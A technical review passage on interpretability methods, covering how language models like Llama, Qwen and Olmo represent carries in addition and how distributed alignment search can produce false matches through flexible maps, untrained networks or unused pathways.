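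This method gets the tens digit right without a carry. The total on the period-10 circle passes a full turn, where someone working on paper would carry the 1. But the network doesn't need to record that, because the period-100 circle adds 17 and 25 as whole numbers rather than digit by digit. A search for a separate carry would fail in such a network, however good it was. A probe might still predict the carry from other quantities, because the carry is 1 exactly when the answer's last digit is smaller than the last digit of 17 (or of 25).

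There is good evidence that Llama uses such circles. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that fall into groups by period. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP only cut it to 86%. The arithmetic also suits this kind of MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The sine and cosine of a sum of angles consist of such products, as in

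$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In the month, weekday and hour tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the starting value through one of their two inputs and to the offset through the other. However, steering the answer by moving its position on the circles required enlarging them to ten times their usual size, which suggests other parts of the network also influence the result.

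### Rough totals, heuristics and separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other accounts of addition in language models that seem at odds with this one. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, which is close to the circle account. Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. Nikankin and colleagues argued that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which separate neurons respond to simple patterns, such as results between 200 and 290 or results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

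These three descriptions overlap, despite their different names. A neuron that responds to a remainder of 4 after division by 5 identifies a position on the period-5 circle, and a neuron that responds to results between 200 and 290 gives the result's approximate size. None of the descriptions requires a carry, but a list of neurons and the patterns they respond to doesn't rule one out, since a network could compute a carry from neurons that each recognise a few pairs of units digits.

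The school algorithm and the rough-total account predict different results when we swap only the information about the units. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 12 + 21. In the school algorithm, the units sum becomes 3 and the carry disappears, so the answer is 33. If the network instead combines a rough total with a last digit, the total stays near 42 and the last digit becomes 3, so the answer is 43.

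Baeumel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B with three-digit numbers. Using sums without carries, they first looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. Replacing the values of the units-column neurons in one sum (the base) with their values from another (the source) often changed only the last digit of the answer. For example, with 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, the result should be 573. The model switched from the base's answer to the predicted one in 51% of pairs.

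They then used sources with a carry, such as 347 + 415 = 762, where the units sum to 12. The school algorithm predicts 582 after the swap, because the new units sum carries a 1 into the tens. The rough-total account also predicts 582, the closest number to 578 that ends in 2. But the probability of 572, the answer without the carry, rose most. Llama has apparently determined the tens digit separately from the last digit by the middle and late layers, where they made the swaps.

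Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism probably handles carries, which would be compatible with a carry variable. But the way they selected neurons weakens this inference. They chose the neurons using sums in which no column carries. A neuron that signals a carry would probably have varied little across those sums, so the selection would tend to leave it out. The swap could then fail to transfer the carry even if the network normally computes it alongside the last digit.

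### A carry that comes in degrees

Addition is harder for models that write one digit at a time, because they write the leftmost digit first and must account for a carry before they have written the columns it comes from. When Baeumel and colleagues looked at Gemma 2 9B as it was about to write the hundreds digit, they found many neurons that depended on the hundreds column, a group only in layers 28 to 31 that depended on the tens, and none that depended on the units. They suggest that the tens group may determine whether a carry is coming.

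Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a way such a model could represent the carry. They studied Qwen3-4B, which also writes single digits, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they define a carry potential from the digit sums r₁, r₂ and so on of the columns to its right:

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the tens column of 17 + 25, Φ is 12/10 = 1.2, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds down. If so, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. They estimate the typical error at 0.05, so the network would get the carry wrong about a third of the time when Φ = 0.98 and almost never when Φ = 1.5. The observed mistakes followed this pattern well, peaking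 near whole numbers with few in between.

They also moved the final layer's activity in a direction that should increase the carry, and the output digit changed from 4 to 5. This test has the same confound as the benchmark's carry-only pairs. They used columns whose digits add up to a number ending in 3, so a carry of 1 always gives 4 and a carry of 2 always gives 5. The direction might represent the carry or just the digit that the model is about to write. Applying it to a column whose digits add up to 6 could distinguish the two, because it should change 7 to 8 if it represents the carry but push the answer towards 5 if it represents the output digit.

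The pattern of mistakes is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on any direction in the network's activity. The network also seems to represent the carry less reliably than the column's own sum. Combining a probe's reading of the sum with the true carry gave the correct digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true sum and a probe's reading of the carry.

A graded carry of this kind is one way to implement the carry variable. The later computation would treat any value between 1 and 2 as a carry of 1, just as the later layers of the equality network could treat any clear difference between two objects as "unequal". But a graded carry doesn't explain the failure in Llama. If Llama held Φ in a few directions, replacing a value of 1.2 with 0.3 should have removed the carry, and DAS should have found those directions. Llama may not need a separate carry, since it reads 17 and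 25 as single tokens and writes 42 in one step.

### Carries in written-out working

A model can also write out its working as text. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B as it wrote out its working for sums of numbers with up to six digits. Dalton compared an early version of the model, fine-tuned on example answers, with the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

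At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which used probes to follow addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cautions that such results don't show that a model follows a carry procedure. Dalton's next experiment supports this caution, because moving Olmo's activity along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than moving it in random directions.

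Dalton chose pairs for the swaps in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect would always fail. Swaps with Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 pairs for the early version and 8 of 64 for the final one. Replacing all the activity at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before the model worked on the column never produced the predicted answer.

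The carry may be hard to change inside Olmo because, once the model has written it down, it can use attention to retrieve it from the text, which a swap at a few tokens does not change. Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of its own working. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking comparable statements chosen at random.

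## Could the search find these variables in a network that does not use them?

A high DAS score shows that directions with the predicted effects exist, but the network might not use them that way on ordinary inputs. The same search might have found equally good directions in a network that works differently, or in one that can't do the task. This possibility matters most for the tests that succeeded, such as the equality network's 1.00, Alpaca's 0.86 for the two price limits and the 98% for a².

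### Untrained networks and random directions

The simplest control is to run the search on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues did this for hierarchical equality in the 2023 paper. They froze untrained networks, which got 50% of the answers right, and varied the number of hidden units while keeping the input at 16 numbers. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

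Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is reassuring for the trained networks, which had only 16 or 32 units. The results for the wide untrained networks are less reassuring, because the search scored higher there despite the random structure. A rotation of 16 units has 120 independent angles, while a rotation of 1,600 units has about 1.3 million, so the search can adjust far more angles in a wide network. If Geiger and colleagues scored the untrained networks on the same trials used to train the rotation, as they did the trained ones, memorisation could explain part of the rise.

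Alpaca's layers are much wider than the equality network's, so it needs its own controls. *Interpretability at Scale* first replaced the learned rotation with a random one, and the both-limits score at layer 10 and token 75 fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The learned directions clearly score better than random ones, but any successful search would pass this control, including one that had found directions the network never uses.

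They also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B model with random weights, which gets almost none of the prompts right. The IIA ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. With 1,000 test examples, chance moves the score by about 1.5 points, so a best result of 69% is not evidence of a price check. The search had learned to make the model output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could also make the model output "dog" and "give".

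This alignment fell to 0% on every transfer test and on a second LLaMA with different random weights, whereas Alpaca's alignments mostly carried over. The gap is partly due to how the two models answer by default. Alpaca normally answers "Yes" or "No" whatever the swap does, so even a useless alignment gets about half of the trials right. The untrained model gives those answers only when the swap makes it do so, so an alignment that stops working scores zero. The comparison is also limited because the control covers only the first layer, while Alpaca's best alignments are deeper.

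Neither reference score is what the follow-up notebook's sampling would give, so estimates for the published scores that assume this sampling are approximate.

### Any algorithm can match any network if the map is free

A network might store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to try other invertible alignment maps. But Sutter and colleagues proved that without some limit on the map, a perfect match means nothing. Any algorithm for a task can then match any network, given five assumptions:

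1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activity pattern that makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
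5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that makes every variable available, whether or not the network uses it. The map gives each activity pattern that can arise naturally a different serial number, and writes a version of that number into every coordinate. In hierarchical equality, for example, the base AABB might be number 57 and the source CDEE number 1,204. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so one can look up the left equality, the first object or any other variable from it.

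Swapping the left block gives a mixture, with 1,204 in that block and 57 everywhere else. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map's builder can choose which activity pattern it turns back into. The builder can work out the high-level model's prediction from the two serial numbers. The source's left pair is unequal and the base's right pair is equal, so the prediction is False. The builder then makes the map turn the mixture into an unused pattern for which the later layers output False.

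There is always an unused pattern available. A small enough change to a pattern leaves the answer the same, so every answer has a continuum of patterns, while there are only countably many possible mixtures. The spare unit keeps the base's serial number even when a trial swaps every variable. When a swap changes nothing, the map has no freedom, so those cases rely on the assumption that the network solves the task.

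A rotation can't set the result for each mixture separately, because once the experimenter has chosen the rotation and the block, the two activity patterns determine the result of every swap. In the equality network's last hidden layer, for example, no rotation can score above 0.75 with balanced inputs, even though the theorem shows that an unrestricted map can match perfectly.

The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely give every input its own activity. They are more cautious about the assumption that every answer is reachable, because a language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. A map that assigns a serial number to every input is an extreme case of overfitting, and nothing guarantees that gradient descent could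 learn one that works on new inputs.

### Non-linear maps on the equality network

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what training can find. On hierarchical equality they compared three kinds of map: groups of whole units, rotations, and a non-linear map called a RevNet. A RevNet splits the activity into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and adds to each half something computed from the other:

$$y_1=x_1+F(x_2),\qquad y_2=x_2+G(y_1)$$

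F and G can be as complicated as the experimenter likes, because subtracting their outputs in reverse order recovers the original activity. The main experiments stacked ten such layers.

With rotations, the main drop came at layer 3, one layer later than in the 2023 table. Sutter and colleagues plot the best of ten runs, apparently each with its own trained network, whereas the 2023 scores come from one trained network per size. If networks vary in how early they merge the two equalities, the best run will tend to come from a network that merges them late.

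With the RevNet, the IIA was close to perfect at all three layers. The weighted sum after layer 3 can't compare the two equalities, so when a swap at layer 3 gives the right answer in every combination, the map itself must have compared the source's left equality with the base's right one. The result shows that both equalities are still recoverable from the layer. It doesn't show that the network keeps them separate to the end and then compares them, or that rotations fail only because they miss them.

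At layer 1, with eight dimensions per equality, the most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues define the first layer's activity as a weighted sum of the inputs, before any ReLU. With 16 inputs and 16 units, random weights almost surely scramble the input in a way that can be reversed. The network has not yet compared any inputs at that point, so here too the map must have learned to do the comparison itself.

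During training, simpler maps gradually became as accurate as more complex ones. This suggests a way to use the comparison with an untrained network, which should need a more complex map than a network that has learned the task. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who use probes had the same problem and never settled it.

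### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

An untrained network is an easy test for the search. A more likely mistake is to conclude that a trained network uses one method when it solves the task by another. Testing for this mistake requires a network whose method is known.

Sutter and colleagues made such networks for a second task, based on the distributive law of logic. The input is three pairs of objects. Let A, B and C stand for whether the first, second and third pairs are equal. The correct answer is

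$$(A\wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C)=B\wedge(A\vee C)$$

The two sides suggest two high-level models. The And-Or-And model computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The And-Or model computes B and "A or C", then checks whether both are true. They always give the same answer but respond differently to swaps.

The researchers trained a separate network to use each model. They chose which second-layer units should hold each variable, performed swaps during training, and adjusted the network until its answers matched the model's. Then they froze each network and searched it for both models. The table shows approximate scores at the second layer.

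| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | Near 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | Near 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Searching with rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while searching with the RevNet did not distinguish between the algorithms. This is the most direct evidence that linear DAS doesn't find every variable it is used to search for. The networks were easy cases, though, because training had already placed each variable in its own group of units.

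Two bases show why the rotation fails on the wrong model. In one, only A and B are true, and in the other, A, B and C are all true. B and "A or C" are true in both. If a swap makes "A and B" false, the And-Or-And model predicts False for the first base, where "B and C" is also false, and True for the second, where "B and C" is true. A layer that held only B and "A or C" would be identical for both bases, so the same swap could not produce different answers for them. The RevNet must have relied on leftover traces of A and C.

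The scores for the wrong algorithm also help in interpreting Alpaca's scores. The experimenters built the trials so that half of the swaps should change the answer, so a swap with no effect scores 0.50. The algorithm that the network had not learned got 30 to 50% of the way from 0.50 to a perfect score. Alpaca's scores for the mid-point and bracket-identity models lie 40 and 48% of the way from their reference scores to its task accuracy. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a network can evidently reach scores at this level without using the proposed variables.

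Networks that had learned the task without being steered were harder to interpret. With rotations, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, which fell towards 0.50 in the later layers. The weighted-sum argument doesn't explain this fall, because a weighted sum can compute "or". With a small, one-layer RevNet, And-Or-And was nearly perfect, while And-Or didn't quite reach that level at the second layer. So the choice of map can change which algorithm seems to fit better. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that these networks may have first learned And-Or-And in a linear form and later stored it non-linearly.

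### Do new inputs expose a false match?

Scoring the alignment on new data is the usual guard against overfitting, but it has limits. The untrained equality networks' scores of over 80% came from trials with new random objects, which a map can compare if it has learned to compare objects in general.

The defence worked better on a language task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small language models. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops as one of them is about to give the other something. Pythia should name the recipient. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person introduced.

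With a RevNet, the researchers found perfect matches in untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. But the training and test prompts shared names. When they tested with different names, the match disappeared in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, which showed that it had depended on the particular names. In the trained version, the RevNet's match stayed perfect and the rotation's remained reasonably high.

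The transfer tests on Alpaca use the same logic. They rule out more when the new inputs differ more from the old ones. In the Pythia experiment, new sentences with familiar names were not different enough.

The other common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the variables linearly. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rotation's score followed the model's own accuracy through training, while an eight-layer RevNet's score was nearly perfect throughout. They find this suggestive but can't give a formal reason to prefer the rotation. They also note that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation may itself have learned part of the task.

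### Swaps that work through unused pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that with a linear map, a swap can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

$$H_1=x,\qquad H_2=0,\qquad H_3=x,\qquad \text{output}=2H_2+H_3$$

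H₁ contains x but does not affect the output. H₂ is always zero, though changing it would change the output. Only H₃ carries x from the input to the output.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, we can swap along the direction that combines H₁ and H₂ equally. The two inputs differ by 4 in H₁ and by 0 in H₂. The swap spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each, so the hidden activity goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x = 1 with x = 5. But H₃ keeps its base value, and the change reached the output through H₂, which is never active on an ordinary input.

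Testing on new inputs can't reveal this false match, because the swap works for every pair of numbers. The direction does contain x because of H₁, but the network doesn't use this direction to produce its output, even though the swap works.

Makelov and colleagues propose checking the direction by removing the part that the next weights map to zero and repeating the swap with what remains. If the effect shrinks a lot, they regard the original direction as illusory.

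Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects the right answer. In the toy network, the obvious faithful choice is to swap H₃ alone, which gives 5. Swapping only the part of that direction that the output weights read gives 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspicious direction, so the check makes the faithful direction look worse.

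| Direction | Full swap | Only the part the weights read | Same part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₃ alone | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| H₁ and H₂ equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The last column matters because the original code rescales this part. Rescaling shrinks the supposed illusion here, whereas Wu and colleagues write that it would make it larger. Both directions then give the full 5, so the faithful direction passes the check, but so does the suspicious one. In this network, at least, neither version of the check separates them.

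Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs make a network's activity vary in some directions and not others, and that there is no reason to expect these directions to exclude ones the next weights ignore. In their view, the swaps reveal facts about how the network represents information. This is a fair defence of the definition, but in the toy example the direction through H₁ and H₂ will still mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally gets x to its output.

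### Has this happened in a language model?

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 on the task of naming the recipient. They searched inside the MLP layers, where activations expand into more dimensions before a weight matrix compresses them, so many directions have no effect on what follows. They also studied factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL.

Wu and colleagues point out that the IIA in the MLP layers was between 0 and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. The argument for an illusion relied instead on how far a swap narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the two names. One swap closed 46.7% of the gap but had an IIA of 4.2%. This measure can be large even when the answer doesn't change. For example, if the probability of one name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has closed about half of the gap, but the model still gives the same name.

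In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, with the source's answer as the target, and scored it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this tests a trivial high-level model that returns the source's answer, and gives the search only one example to fit.

These criticisms show that the GPT-2 experiments are not examples of an unused pathway producing a high IIA. Such examples could still exist, and the comparison of DAS with full swaps in *Whose Effect Is It?* is a reason to keep looking for them.

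This kind of error is unlikely in the equality network. Its hidden layers all have the same width, and a trained square weight matrix will rarely ignore a direction completely, though a unit that ReLU normally keeps at zero could serve as H₂. The error is more plausible in Alpaca. Each price check occupied a few hundred dimensions, and Makelov and colleagues report that the effect also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension. Alpaca's transfer results don't rule it out, because a swap through an idle pathway could carry over to a new bracket just as well. The block of dimensions found by the search would still have to contain the result of the price check, so the question is whether Alpaca uses that copy.

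### Does activity outside the normal range reveal the problem?

The toy swap sets H₂ to 2, a value it never has on an ordinary input, so one possible check is to look for swaps that push activity outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measures this shift with the Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

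DAS caused drift, as in the price experiment, but so did two other common methods, one that moves the activity along the average difference between two groups of inputs and one that uses sparse autoencoders. Drift is therefore too common to be a sign of a false match by itself. Even the faithful swap in the toy network causes it, since replacing H₃ gives (1, 0, 5), whereas H₁ and H₃ are always equal on ordinary inputs. A better sign would be that the effect on the answer depends on the unnatural part of the new activity. When the price test was rerun with a penalty on drift, the IIA stayed as high as before, which is mild evidence that the effect there did not depend on the unnatural part.

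It can also be hard to tell whether a direction is idle. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studies numbers in language models and splits each DAS swap into two parts, one that directly affects the model's next digit and one that doesn't. Taking both parts from the same source reproduces the original swap, which made the model write the intended number 79.9% of the time on average.

The researchers then took the two parts from different sources whose numbers began with the same digit. The part with no direct effect on the next digit still affected the rest of the number, and the effect depended on which number the part came from. Checking only the next digit would have classed that part as having no effect. Anyone who applies Makelov and colleagues' approach to arithmetic should therefore check the whole written answer.

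### Controls that the arithmetic tests still lack

The main equality, price and arithmetic scores all come from linear maps, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Each score is stronger evidence of a real match if the same search was also run where any match would be false, and found none.

The a² − b² network has the clearest control of this kind. At the same layer, with the same sort of map, the search scored 98% for a² and 1% for a + b. The success with a² could still come from a pathway the network doesn't normally use, but the network was also faster than a new network at learning to compute a², a result that doesn't involve swaps. The equality network shows a similar contrast, since the score for the first object stayed near 0.50.

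Nothing comparable exists for the order in which GPT-2 adds three numbers. The search could choose up to 256 directions from 4,608, and Geiger and colleagues found that random structure starts to help in large layers. X+Y also matched only partly in the middle layers, and a rotation found a partial match for the unused algorithm in the distributive-law networks too. Following the way those networks were made, an experimenter could train a copy of GPT-2 to add Y and Z first, using swaps during training, and then run the original search for X+Y. If X+Y scored as well there as it did in the ordinary network, its lead over the other partial sums would be weak evidence about the order of addition.

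The failed searches for a carry have the reverse problem, since a rotation would miss a carry stored non-linearly. A more flexible map might find one, although the BlackboxNLP entry with a non-linear step did no better than ordinary DAS. Such a result would be evidence that the trained network uses a carry only if the same map failed to find one in an untrained Llama.
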